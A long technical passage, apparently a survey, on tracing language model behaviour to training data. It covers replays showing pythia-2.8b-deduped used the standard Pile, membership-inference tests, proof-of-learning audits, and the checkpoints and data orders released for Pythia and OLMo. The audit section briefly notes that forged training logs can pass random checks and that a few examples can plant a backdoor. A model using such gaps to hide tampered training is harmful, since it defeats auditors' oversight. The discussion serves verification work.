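
The standard Pile came closer in every setup, although the model's name implies the deduplicated Pile. Accumulating fewer micro-batches also brought the replay closer, and the effect was large enough that the deduplicated Pile with 8 micro-batches came closer than the standard Pile with 16. Someone who tested each dataset on a different cluster could therefore identify the wrong dataset if the number of micro-batches also differed.

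The author concludes that gradient accumulation mattered most, but the experiments don't isolate its effect, because at a fixed batch size, less accumulation requires more GPUs or larger micro-batches. Eight A100s with micro-batches of 16 needed 8 accumulation rounds instead of 16, yet the distances barely changed, at 2.69 and 3.01. The number of GPUs may matter as much. GPU type, attention kernel and software version each changed the distance by 0.02 or less.

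As a control, the author replayed the 70-million-parameter pythia-70m-deduped, whose data nobody had questioned.

| Step | Distance, deduplicated | Distance, standard | Cosine, deduplicated | Cosine, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 128 | 3.89 | 5.06 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| 512 | 38.11 | 42.33 | 0.9897 | 0.9873 |
| 1,000 | 113.34 | 121.67 | 0.9326 | 0.9222 |

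Here the deduplicated Pile, the correct dataset, came closer, as expected. But even with this data, the cosine similarity had fallen to 0.933 by step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through the original run.

Rounding may not explain all of that drift. The author also tried different shuffles of the deduplicated data and compared the results at step 128. Two shuffles that put different texts first gave almost the same distance, 3.89 and 3.93. If either had been the original order, its distance should have been much smaller than the other's, because different batches normally change the weights far more than rounding does. A third shuffle gave 5.14, slightly worse than the wrong dataset. The replay may therefore have used the right documents in the wrong order, and a small difference in distance may reflect the order instead of the documents.

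The author also compared pythia-2.8b-deduped with two earlier 2.8B models, one trained on the standard Pile and the other on the deduplicated Pile. It was closer to the model trained on the standard Pile at all four steps compared, with a final cosine similarity of 0.456, against 0.418 for the other model. The author calls this signal extremely noisy and the evidence as a whole "convincing but not conclusive".

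### Palimpsestic membership inference

A method that needs no replay gives stronger evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model comes from a particular training run. Language models retain traces of early training texts but tend to memorize later ones better, so a model should assign slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in its own training order.

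The test has three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of sequences x₁, …, xₙ from the training record, with the steps t₁, …, tₙ that used them.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of each sequence under the suspect model, and subtract its log-likelihood under a reference model known to be independent of the run. The subtraction removes much of the variation between easy and difficult texts.
3. Compute the rank correlation between these differences and the steps.

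If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model would favour later texts only by chance. This allows an exact p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as large as the one observed. Correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many sequences. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.16 with 10,000 sequences, but about 10⁻²³ with a million.

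Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 fine-tuned from OLMo. All but four of the Pythia derivatives had p-values of at most 10⁻⁸. The four exceptions were the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, and three of them had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Every OLMo derivative had a p-value below 10⁻⁴. After another 544 billion tokens of pretraining, the final model of the first OLMo version still correlated with the order of the data in its first pass, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

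A related test uses only text written by a model and looks for phrases that also occur in particular training batches. It needs far more text. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, 640,000 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.3, and 19.2 million gave 0.00026. Another version retrains the end of the run on reshuffled data and compares how likely the text is under the original and retrained models. For OLMo 2 7B, which already had suitable checkpoints, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014.

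For pythia-2.8b-deduped, the test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ in favour of the standard Pile. The replay and this test agree even though they use different properties of the model, so the published weights very probably come from training on the standard Pile. Neither shows whether EleutherAI trained on the wrong files or uploaded the wrong model under that name. Either way, someone who uses the documented data order would score the wrong texts at every step.

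It is unclear who noticed the problem first. The blog post credits unnamed researchers who were tracing where open models' data came from. This description fits Kuditipudi and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2025, but they mention the finding only in passing and don't claim to be the first.

The test is useful for checking a release before attribution because it needs only the weights and the data order. But it detects only a broad trend over the run, so a record with a few hundred missing documents, or with neighbouring batches swapped, would give almost the same correlation.

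### Re-running segments of a claimed record

Proof-of-learning checks the record in more detail. The developer keeps a log of checkpoints θᵢ and the data xᵢ used between them. In the definition given by *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a log is valid if every segment satisfies

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where g is the training procedure, d is a distance between weights and ε is a tolerance for rounding. A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Errors can't build up over the whole run, because each segment starts from the developer's own state. For a model trained with Adam, that state has to include the moments.

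Verifiers usually check only some segments, since checking all of them takes as much compute as training. The original scheme used a rule of thumb to choose them, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that later papers found ways to fake a log that passed. *SciCheck* (2026) makes this harder by requiring the developer to publish hashes of the checkpoints before the random draw of segments, so the developer can't know which segments to fake well. *SciCheck* also lets the developer delete the other checkpoints, so passing it doesn't guarantee that enough remain for attribution.

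Random checks find large-scale fraud but can easily miss a small change. The chance that 44 random checks miss every false segment is less than 1 per cent if a tenth of the segments are false, but about 96 per cent if only one in 1,000 is. Donaghy and colleagues regard this as a serious gap, because a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

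The tolerance can also let a log pass when it lists the wrong texts. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes forged logs that replace some training examples with others that produce almost the same updates. Attribution scores depend on the same gradients, so they would look equally plausible but credit the wrong texts. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds checks for hidden extra data, such as comparing how far the weights moved in neighbouring segments, with randomly chosen segments from the whole run as a baseline.

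Bit-exact replay removes the need for a tolerance when comparing results. Open-1B's audit program does the work of every GPU in the original cluster, one after another, on a single machine. It adds the gradients in the same order and compares the result with the published hash. Any change to the data that alters the update, however slightly, would make the check fail. However, Rhyner and colleagues note that the Open-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of devices.

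The audit also takes time. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 GPU would need about 15 minutes to check a full-size batch and about 2.4 years to check all 80,957 steps. They therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. Any step that nobody has checked could still contain a false entry. Even a complete audit proves only that the listed data produced the weights, and doesn't show whether those data are biased or harmful.

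Developers who won't publish their data could still allow such checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes giving the full record to a data centre that both sides trust, which would re-run parts of the training. This could confirm the architecture, settings and data, but outsiders still couldn't attribute the model's behaviour to particular texts.

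Similar loss curves are much weaker evidence than any of these checks. Amirkhanyan and colleagues retrained Olmo 3 7B on Google TPUs from the original step-0 weights. Their loss followed the published curve over 1.41 million steps, even though they used a simpler learning-rate schedule. At one point a bug in the data loader made their run appear better than the original, and only tests on unseen text showed that the model was memorizing its data.

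### Inexact replay and attribution

Deng and colleagues broke down the error that remained in a small image classifier's attribution scores once the formula matched the optimizer. Most of it came from the linear approximation of the change in the weights. Numerical effects and all higher-order terms together were consistently small. This result comes from short runs and is weak evidence about replaying a long run on different hardware.

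Methods that use the published checkpoints directly, such as TracInCP and SOURCE, don't need a replay. Rounding changes the last digits of their gradients, which hardly matters when the scores are approximate.

For short windows, an inexact replay is probably good enough. A user who starts from a full training state with the right batches should stay close to the original for the next hundred steps or so. Cosine similarity is a poor way to check this, because both runs start from the same weights and stay similar even if the updates are wrong. *SciCheck* instead compares the final difference with the distance that the weights moved:

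relative error = ‖θ′ₑ − θₑ‖ / ‖θₑ − θₐ‖,

where θₐ and θₑ are the published weights at the start and end of the segment and θ′ₑ is the result of the replay. If the published weights moved by 10 and the replay ended 0.1 away from them, the error is 1 per cent. An error near 100 per cent means that the replay missed the published end point by as much as the run had moved.

Replaying a whole run inexactly is much less useful. Small differences grow until the replay produces a different model. In the *MathaMAGICal* experiments, scores for individual blocks did not carry over even between runs that differed only in seed. A replay from step 0 can still help identify the dataset, as it did for Pythia.

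Measuring the effect of removing a single text requires more precision, because the effect may be smaller than the random difference between two runs with identical settings. The user has to eliminate that randomness between their own runs with and without the text, but neither run has to match the developer's bit for bit. Similarly, REPLAY, by Engstrom and colleagues, only has to recover its own intermediate states exactly. Deterministic mode on the user's own hardware is therefore enough in both cases.

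## What Pythia released

Pythia is a family of language models that EleutherAI built for studying how models change during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the standard Pile and once on the deduplicated Pile, for a total of 16 models. Within each version of the Pile, all eight sizes trained on the same batches in the same order, so a user who finds the step at which one model trained on a text knows the step for the other seven.

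Pythia's training record is nearly complete, but its files are spread over many Hugging Face repositories, some of which contain the wrong weights.

### Inventory

| Artifact | What EleutherAI released |
|---|---|
| Weight checkpoints | 154 per model: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000 |
| Batches | 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at every step, or 2,097,152 tokens |
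| Data order | the tokenized data, and a script that shows the contents of the batch at any step |
| Configuration | the settings files and the training code, GPT-NeoX |
| Learning rates | a peak of 10⁻³ for the smallest model, down to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the two largest, with decay to a tenth of the peak |
| Optimizer states | separate repositories, with all 154 steps listed for the 1B model and uneven coverage elsewhere |
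| Hardware | the GPU type (A100 with 40 GB) and the number of GPUs, for example 32 for the 70M model and 64 for the 1B model |
| Software | two container recipes, of which the one with PyTorch 1.10 and CUDA 11.1 matches the original runs |

Biderman and colleagues found no comparable family at the time with more than 30 checkpoints for every model. Pythia has 154 per model, 12 of them in the first 1,000 steps, when the weights change fastest. After that, the checkpoints can be too far apart to show when a skill appears. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* comes from a 2026 study of a brief dip in a model's ability to work out whom a sentence refers to. The researchers retrained the model with a checkpoint every 50 steps to see the dip, which reached its lowest point at step 2,850. Their checkpoints come from a new run, so they can't fill the gaps between those from the original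 run.

Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. That is one pass over the standard Pile but about 1.45 passes over the deduplicated version, which has 207 billion tokens. Many texts therefore appear at two different steps in the deduplicated runs.

### Optimizer states

According to its early documentation, EleutherAI provided the optimizer states only on request by email. It has since uploaded many of them to repositories whose names begin with neox-ckpt-pythia. These contain native checkpoints that GPT-NeoX saved during training, whereas the main repositories contain only weights, converted for use with Hugging Face's software.

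According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, the repository for the 1B model covers all 154 steps. For each step, it contains the weights of every layer, a file of other model states, Adam's moments and the configuration file. EleutherAI trained with ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing the optimizer state among the GPUs, so the moments for each step are split across several files. To compute AdamW-influence, a user has to join these files and match each moment to its weight.

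Coverage at other sizes is less clear. The Pythia Paths note *Pythia*, an independent review of the released files, describes the naming and coverage of the native repositories as inconsistent. It links to a native checkpoint of the 70M model at step 1,000. At 2.8B, only one of the four native repositories has sound weights. Researchers should check the file list for their model and steps before planning a study that needs the moments.

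The sampled native files also include the position in the learning-rate schedule and the random-number state, which may not matter much because the configuration of EleutherAI's *pythia-31m* turns off dropout in the attention and hidden layers. One can calculate the position in the training data from the step number, because the batch size never changes.

These files should be enough to continue training, but the Pythia Paths note rightly treats exact continuation as unproven until someone replays a step and gets the same result. Pythia's early checkpoints make this test easy. A user can load the full state at step 1, train on the next batch and compare the result with the published state at step 2.

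The state saved at step 1 also lets users check that they have the right first batch. Adam's first moment starts at zero, so after one update it must equal (1 − β₁) times the gradient of that batch, apart from any clipping and rounding. If the saved moment is very different from this, the user probably has the wrong batch, unless the program skipped the update. Later in the run, users have to replay 1,000 steps to get from one published checkpoint to the next.

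### The Pile in training order

EleutherAI directs users to two Hugging Face repositories for the tokenized Pile, one for each version. EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* has 20 data files of 30 GB each, a last one of 78.3 MB and an index. The data files total 600.08 GB, which is exactly what the run requires, counting the extra token that GPT-NeoX gives each sequence. This match is good evidence that none of the run's data is missing, though it can't show that the data is in the right order.

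Users who need only a few batches can avoid the full download by using pietrolesci's *pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled*, which provides the deduplicated sequences as tables searchable online by batch number.

The original text is harder to get. EleutherAI's official repository, *pile*, contains a description and a loading script but no data. The script no longer works with version 4.0.0 or later of Hugging Face's datasets library, as the training-library developer Oumi (2025) warns in its code. EleutherAI's model description *Pythia-14M-deduped* still refers readers to the Pile's website or a community mirror. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* introduces a successor made of openly licensed text, but it can't replace the Pile in an attribution study of Pythia because Pythia wasn't trained on it.

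Computing scores requires only the tokens. Studying the effect of a particular document also requires the text and its division into documents, because the ordered files join documents without separators. For the deduplicated Pile, *pile-deduped* largely solves this problem by decoding the tokens into text, document by document. In its author's tests, about 0.1 per cent of the data differed slightly from the original, for instance in its angle brackets. pietrolesci also provides the index files that GPT-NeoX used to pack these documents into sequences. With the decoded documents and the index files, a user can trace a document to the training steps that used it.

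### Faulty 2.8B checkpoints

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* compared ten repositories of 2.8B models and found corrupt weights in four of them. The table leaves out two older repositories, named 2.7b, whose contents are identical to the v0 models.

| Repositories | Standard Pile | Deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-2.8b-v0 and pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 | no fault found | no fault found |
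| neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b and neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped | the final v0 weights at every step | the final v0 weights at every step |
| neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 and neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped-v1 | the same weights at every step, almost identical to the final deduplicated model | no fault found |
| pythia-2.8b and pythia-2.8b-deduped | one of two faults, depending on the file format | no fault found |

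These faults are easy to miss because the files load normally and attribution methods still produce scores. If every checkpoint has the same weights, TracInCP multiplies the same gradient product by the sum of the learning rates. The ranking is the same as from one checkpoint, although the user believes it reflects the whole run. SOURCE likewise loses all information about how gradients and curvature changed.

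The weights a program gets from pythia-2.8b depend on which files it loads. The single-file versions have the same weights at every step. The version split into several files changes from step to step, but each checkpoint is a copy of pythia-2.8b-deduped at that step. The replay experiments and the memorization test indicate that pythia-2.8b-deduped very probably trained on the standard Pile. If so, the standard data order is the right one for the split files and also for pythia-2.8b-deduped, even though its name implies the deduplicated order.

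EleutherAI was repairing the corrupt files when the blog post appeared. Before using any 2.8B repository, researchers should compare the checksums of two distant steps. Identical checksums mean the files are identical, but different checksums don't prove that the weights differ, because converting a file can change its checksum without changing the weights. The Pythia Paths note found a possible case at 70M, where the final checkpoint and the default download of the deduplicated model match in one file format but not in another. Comparing the weights directly would settle such cases.

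The safest choice for studying the standard Pile at 2.8B is pythia-2.8b-v0. It has no checkpoints before step 1,000, and the native repository with its weights repeats the final checkpoint. It therefore suits TracInCP and SOURCE but not replay.

A smaller gap affects the largest model, pythia-12b. In *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, the user yumpus reported that a weight file was missing from that checkpoint. Methods that use only a few checkpoints can use a neighbouring one instead.

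### Step labels, learning rates and initialization

EleutherAI retrained the whole suite to remove differences in how the model sizes were trained. The earlier models, marked v0, are still useful at 2.8B, but at some other sizes their step labels and learning rates can be misleading.

EleutherAI confirms that the v0 models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters used batches of about 4 million tokens, twice the current size. They therefore needed only 71,500 updates. According to the Pythia Paths note, EleutherAI doubled these models' step labels so that the same label would correspond to the same amount of text at every model size. Their checkpoint labelled step 1,000 comes from update 500.

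Someone who takes the labels literally would count twice as many updates as the run made. In SOURCE, this doubles K, the number of steps in a segment, which squares the share of an earlier change that remains after the segment. A true share of 0.37 would become 0.14. A formula that tracks individual steps also has to divide each example's gradient by 2,048 instead of 1,024. The current models all use a batch of 1,024, so this affects only work with the v0 files.

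The v0 models also differed in their learning rate schedules. At 6.9B and 12B the rate fell to zero by the end of training, while at the smaller sizes it stopped at a tenth of the peak. Texts from the last steps of the two large runs therefore had almost no direct effect on the final weights. In the retrained models the rate always stops at a tenth of the peak, so applying their schedule to the two large v0 runs would greatly overstate the influence of those texts.

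Even after retraining, the Pythia models were not all initialized the same way. According to the Pythia Paths note, the current configurations for 6.9B and 12B leave out one initialization setting, so these models started from a different distribution of weights than the smaller ones. Only another training run could remove this difference. It causes no error in attribution within one model, because the step-0 checkpoint contains the actual starting weights. But if a text has a different effect at 6.9B than at 2.8B, the initialization could be part of the reason.

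### PolyPythias

PolyPythias, which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues presented in 2025, adds runs of the smaller Pythia models with different random seeds. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* describes 45 main runs, nine at each of five sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection on Hugging Face also lists six 160M runs that vary the seed for weight initialization and the seed for data order separately.

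| Runs | Number | Initial weights | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| seed1 to seed9 at 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 45 | different in each run | different in each run |
| pythia-160m-data-seed1 to 3 | 3 | same as pythia-160m | different in each run |
| pythia-160m-weight-seed1 to 3 | 3 | different in each run | same as pythia-160m |

Unlike the main runs, the six separate runs can be used to test whether an influence score depends more on a model's initial weights or on when the text appeared in training. In the weight-seed runs, a given text is in the same batch at the same step as in pythia-160m, so any change in its score comes from the initial weights or the different path that training took from them. In the data-seed runs, the initial weights are the same as in pythia-160m, but the text appears at a different step and in a batch with different texts. With only three extra runs of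 each kind, the comparison would be rough.

With the main runs, researchers can also average scores over ten models of one size, including the original, to estimate a text's effect in a typical run. Two of the 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden rises in the loss, so the average at that size should also be computed without them.

Each run has the usual 154 weight checkpoints and an index file with its data order. The documentation doesn't list optimizer states. Each index file contains 147,164,160 sequences, but the 143,000 training steps used only the first 146,432,000. A program should ignore the last 732,160 positions in each order. EleutherAI's model description gives the original runs' seed as 1234, but the collection labels pythia-160m, one of those runs, "seed 0".

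Until late February 2026, according to the Pythia Paths note, the repositories pythia-14m and pythia-31m contained models trained on the deduplicated Pile, while seeds 1 to 9 had used the standard version. The published comparisons between the original run (seed 0) and the other seeds at these sizes therefore mix the effect of the seed with that of the data.

EleutherAI has since moved the earlier models to pythia-14m-deduped and pythia-31m-deduped and put models trained on the standard Pile under the old names. The PolyPythias collection now lists both deduplicated models, and Mixpeek's *pythia-14m*, a copy of the model's tags, lists the standard Pile as the model's training data. But the description of Pythia-14M-deduped still includes the claim that no standard version exists.

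The new files correct the repositories, but any earlier attribution study that combined the old weights with the standard data order scored texts at steps where the model had trained on different texts. Even a correct study may now be hard to repeat, because the same repository name loads a different model. Recording the identifier that Hugging Face gives each version of a repository, along with the model's name, avoids this problem.

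## What OLMo released

OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its training data, code and logs along with the weights. OLMo's training runs use up to 6 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. They are also harder to follow, because Ai2 trains the newer models in several stages and often averages the weights from several runs to make the final model.

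### Inventory

*Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) presented the first OLMo models, which Ai2 released in February 2024. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) described the second generation, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) described the third.

| Artifact | First OLMo | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
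| Sizes | 1B, 7B | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 7B, 32B |
| Pretraining tokens | 2 to 2.46 trillion | 3.9 to 6.1 trillion | 5.9 trillion (7B), 5.5 trillion (32B) |
| Later stages | 1,000 extra steps at 7B | one, on 50 to 300 billion tokens per run | two, on 50 to 100 billion tokens each |
| Weight checkpoints | over 500, every 1,000 steps | mostly every 1,000 steps | all intermediate checkpoints, labelled by stage and step |
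| Optimizer and trainer states | on a separate server, with only some confirmed as restored after a deletion | separate lists of native checkpoints | a native checkpoint for the 7B model |
| Configuration | training code and settings | a file or script for each run | training scripts and a table of settings for each stage |
| Logs | all recorded metrics | public logs | public logs |
| Corpus | Dolma | one mix for each stage | one mix for each stage |
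| Data order | tools that list the data at each step | seeds, data file lists and code | data mixes and code |

The configuration files are worth checking even when a paper gives the settings. Groeneveld and colleagues list the 1B model's warmup as 2,000 steps in a table but 5,000 in the text. At step 1,000, the learning rate would be half its peak with the shorter warmup and a fifth with the longer one, so an example's direct effect would differ by a factor of 2.5.

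Some settings also change the formula. The first OLMo runs clipped gradients only after warmup. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 add a small stabilizing term, the z-loss, to the training loss and exempt the embeddings (the weights that represent individual tokens) from weight decay. An attribution program that left out the z-loss or applied weight decay to the embeddings would not match these runs. Ettinger and colleagues plot the gradient norm for both Olmo 3 sizes, so users can probably calculate the clipping factor from the logs if the logs include the norm for every step.

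### Weight files and full training states

Most users download OLMo from Hugging Face, where each checkpoint is a separate version of a model's repository. These copies contain only weights. Ai2's training programs saved native checkpoints during the run, which Ai2 keeps on another server and lists by address in its code repositories. A native checkpoint of the first OLMo-7B has separate files for the weights and the optimizer state. It also includes the trainer state, which records the program's position in the run.

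In February 2025, a researcher who wanted to continue training OLMo-7B from early checkpoints found that the optimizer and trainer states were gone, and asked on GitHub where to find them (rahuln, 2025, *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*). Two days later, a maintainer replied that Ai2 had deleted them by mistake and was restoring them. The first five checkpoints were back on 2 March. rahuln then asked for states from before step 5,000, where the public list begins. On 4 March, the maintainer confirmed that Ai2 still had them and promised to upload them that week.

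The issue is still open, and only five checkpoints are confirmed to have been restored. Anyone who needs the others should test their addresses before planning a study. The weights on Hugging Face are enough for TracInCP and SOURCE, but AdamW-influence and exact replay from the middle of the run need the native files.

Ai2 lists native checkpoints for OLMo 2 in two repositories. The older one, *OLMo*, covers the 1B, 7B and 13B models, with a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps. *OLMo-core* (2024) covers the 32B model, and its example command for the second stage loads the native checkpoint from the last step of the first. A newer version of these instructions points to a native checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B.

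These lists don't show whether every checkpoint includes an optimizer state, but the file sizes give a quick indication. For a 32B model, a checkpoint with 32-bit weights takes about 128 GB without Adam's moments and 384 GB with them.

Users also need the older repository's training program to replay the 7B and 13B runs, because the repository's configuration files for these models don't work with OLMo-core. Ai2 no longer maintains that repository.

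### Gaps in the checkpoints

OLMo 2's checkpoints are spaced less regularly than the lists suggest. In *Stage clarifications*, Neelectric checked the 7B model's Hugging Face repository with a quick script and found seven expected first-stage checkpoints missing, including steps 100,000 and 317,000, and extra checkpoints at steps such as 150, 600 and 2,150. An Ai2 staff member replied that no strict rule required intervals of 1,000 steps. The gaps hardly matter for SOURCE, but where a checkpoint is missing, a user comparing a replay with the published weights would have to run 2,000 steps instead of 1,000 to reach the next one.

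Some checkpoints were late or incomplete. Ai2 uploaded the 7B model's intermediate second-stage checkpoints after the model's release, as it confirmed when ethanc8 asked for them in *Add intermediate checkpoints?*. For the 32B model, KnutJaegersberg reported in *Steps stage 1 incomplete weights?* that weight files were missing from what looked like the last two first-stage checkpoints, and Ai2 promised to upload the complete files. The two checkpoints were from steps 97,000 and 98,000 of 721,901. They probably appeared last because the website sorted the names as text instead of numbers. Programs that choose a checkpoint by its position in such a list can select the wrong one for the same reason.

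The early checkpoints of the 1B model come from two runs. The main repository has the original run's checkpoints at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. Ai2 later trained again from the original step-0 weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. According to Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*, the new checkpoints aren't identical to the original ones because training is nondeterministic.

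The new checkpoints are useful for measuring how far a replay drifts, although they can't fill the gaps in the original run. A user can compute the relative error from *SciCheck* for the first 10,000 steps. A small error would support using the new checkpoints as approximate substitutes at nearby steps.

### Stage boundaries

Ai2 pretrains OLMo 2 mostly on web text, then trains it on a smaller mix of high-quality text and synthetic mathematics in a second stage called midtraining. Olmo 3 also has a third stage that teaches the model to handle longer texts. The data and the learning-rate schedule change between stages, and other settings often do too. The table gives the settings for Olmo 3 7B.

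| Setting | Pretraining | Midtraining | Long-context extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Tokens per sequence | 8,192 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Sequences per batch | 512 | 256 | 64 |
| Warmup | 2,000 steps | none | 200 steps |
| Peak learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.074 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.074 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Final learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| GPUs | 512 | 128 | 256 |

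At the first boundary, the learning rate rises almost sevenfold and the batch size halves. The factor ηₛ/b in the SGD-influence formula is therefore about 14 times larger for the first midtraining batch than for the last pretraining batch. An attribution program that kept using the pretraining schedule after the boundary would greatly underestimate the direct effect of the new data.

The learning rate before the boundary is also easy to get wrong. Ai2 planned a cosine decay over 5 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 7B but stopped at about 3.9 trillion, when the rate was about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, twice the planned final value. For Olmo 3 7B, Ai2 stretched the second half of the schedule to cover the whole corpus, so no single cosine curve fits the run.

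In the third stage, Olmo 3's training program stops cutting the joined text at fixed intervals and instead packs documents together to fit each sequence. It also masks the text so that the model can't use one document to predict another, and it changes how some layers represent token positions. A gradient from this stage is correct only if the user computes it with that stage's model code and masking.

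Ai2 doesn't say in its overview of the OLMo 2 stages whether the optimizer restarts at each boundary, but the training script or the first saved state after the boundary should show this. The direct effect of a restart would be brief if Ai2 kept the first OLMo's β₂ of 0.95, because less than 1 per cent of the old second moment would remain after 100 steps even without a restart.

A document can appear in more than one stage. OLMo 2 draws on the same collections of Wikipedia pages and academic papers in both stages, and about two thirds of Olmo 3's long-context mix comes from its midtraining mix. To find such a document's total effect, a user has to add up its effects in every stage that used it.

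Ai2 trained the second stage of OLMo 2 1B three times from the same checkpoint, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different order. The record must therefore identify the exact run.

| Seed | Name in the repository | Steps | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42069 | ingredient 1 | 23,852 | comparison run |
| 666 | ingredient 2 | 23,852 | comparison run |
| 42 | ingredient 3 | 23,852 | final model |

Suppose a text appears a tenth of the way through the run with seed 42 and nine tenths of the way through the run with seed 666. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, as it does in the second stage at 7B and 13B, it is nine times higher when the text appears in the seed 42 run. Using the order from seed 666 to explain the final model would understate the text's direct effect by a factor of nine.

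The ingredient names are easy to confuse, because seed 42 is ingredient 3 at 1B but ingredient 1 at 7B. Ai2's list also gives a misleading 11,931 steps for the 13B model's run on 300 billion tokens, which needs about 35,763 steps at 8.4 million tokens per batch.

Researchers can still use the two comparison runs to measure how much a text's score depends on when the model trained on it, because all three runs share the first stage and differ only in the order of the second-stage data.

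### Averaged final weights

For most of the larger models, Ai2 averages the weights of several runs or checkpoints, which is called model souping. Ettinger and colleagues found that averaging two midtraining runs of Olmo 3 32B produced a model that scored 2.9 points higher in mathematics than one run and 1.6 points higher than the other.

| Model | Final base weights |
|---|---|
| First OLMo, 1B and 7B | one run |
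| OLMo 2 1B | one second-stage run |
| OLMo 2 7B | average of three second-stage runs |
| OLMo 2 13B | average of four second-stage runs |
| OLMo 2 32B | average of three or four second-stage runs |
| Olmo 3 7B | one midtraining run, with no averaging reported for the long-context stage |
| Olmo 3 32B | average of two midtraining runs, followed by an average of the last three checkpoints of one long-context run |

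Ai2's publications give different accounts of which runs were averaged to make OLMo 2 32B. The OLMo-core instructions list two runs on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion. Ettinger and colleagues list four runs, and their total token count is consistent with three runs on 100 billion and one on 300 billion. If the weights of all the runs are available, a user can average the three runs and the four runs separately and compare each result with the final model.

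Averaging changes the attribution formula in a simple way. Suppose M runs end with the weights θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᴹ⁾, and the final model is their average:

θ̄ = (1/M) · (θ⁽¹⁾ + … + θ⁽ᴹ⁾).

Let w be the weight of the training example z* in the training loss, where 1 means that the runs use it normally and 0 means that they leave it out. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

dθ̄/dw = (1/M) · (dθ⁽¹⁾/dw + … + dθ⁽ᴹ⁾/dw).

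If d⁽ᵐ⁾ is the change in the final weights of run m when z* is left out, the estimated effect on the query loss is

effect ≈ ∇ℓ(q, θ̄)ᵀ · (1/M) · (d⁽¹⁾ + … + d⁽ᴹ⁾).

The query gradient comes from the averaged model, but each change d⁽ᵐ⁾ depends on the data order, learning rates and states of one run, so every averaged run needs its own record.

For example, in the two-step run on x = 1 and x = 3, leaving out x = 1 changed the final weight by −0.45 in the original order and by +0.05 in the reverse order. If the final model were the average of both runs, its weight would change by −0.20. Someone with only the first run's record would estimate −0.45, more than twice the true change.

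For OLMo 2 7B, the calculation starts with the query gradient at the averaged weights and propagates it backwards through each of the three second-stage runs. At their shared starting checkpoint, the program averages the three results and continues with a single backward pass through the first stage. If the optimizer state carried over between stages, the program must also average the derivatives with respect to the optimizer's moments.

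An example that appears in only one of the runs has its effect divided by three. The average weights all four runs of the 13B model equally, although one trained on three times as many tokens as each of the others.

The calculation is slightly different for Olmo 3 32B, because its final average combines checkpoints from steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921 of the same run. A text used at step 11,500 affects only the last checkpoint, while one used at step 10,500 affects the last two. The backward pass starts at step 11,921 with a third of the query gradient and adds another third at step 11,000 and again at step 10,000. It then splits to follow the two midtraining runs back to the end of pretraining, where the two branches rejoin.

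The long-context run started from weights averaged across midtraining runs. No midtraining run produced optimizer moments for those averaged weights, so Ai2 must have restarted the moments, averaged them or taken them from one of the runs. The 200-step warmup is consistent with a restart but doesn't prove one. A full training state from the start of the long-context run would show which of these Ai2 did.

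### Rebuilding the data order

Groeneveld and colleagues state that users can reconstruct the exact contents of every batch from the released files. This takes several steps:

1. Identify the stage and run that produced the checkpoint. Ai2's *Olmo-3-1025-7B* explains the labels for Olmo 3, where stage1, stage2 and stage3 stand for pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension.
2. Find the configuration of that run, with its list of token files, sequence length, batch size and seed.
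3. Run the matching version of the data loader without training the model, or load the saved index file if it is available. Either gives the shuffled list of sequence numbers.
4. Select the sequences for the step. With b sequences per batch and counting from one, step k uses positions (k − 1)b + 1 to kb.
5. Look up each sequence in the token files and decode it. In the first OLMo's data, a special token marks the end of each document.

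OLMo 2's configuration files let the training program read the data over the internet, but Ai2 recommends downloading it for large jobs.

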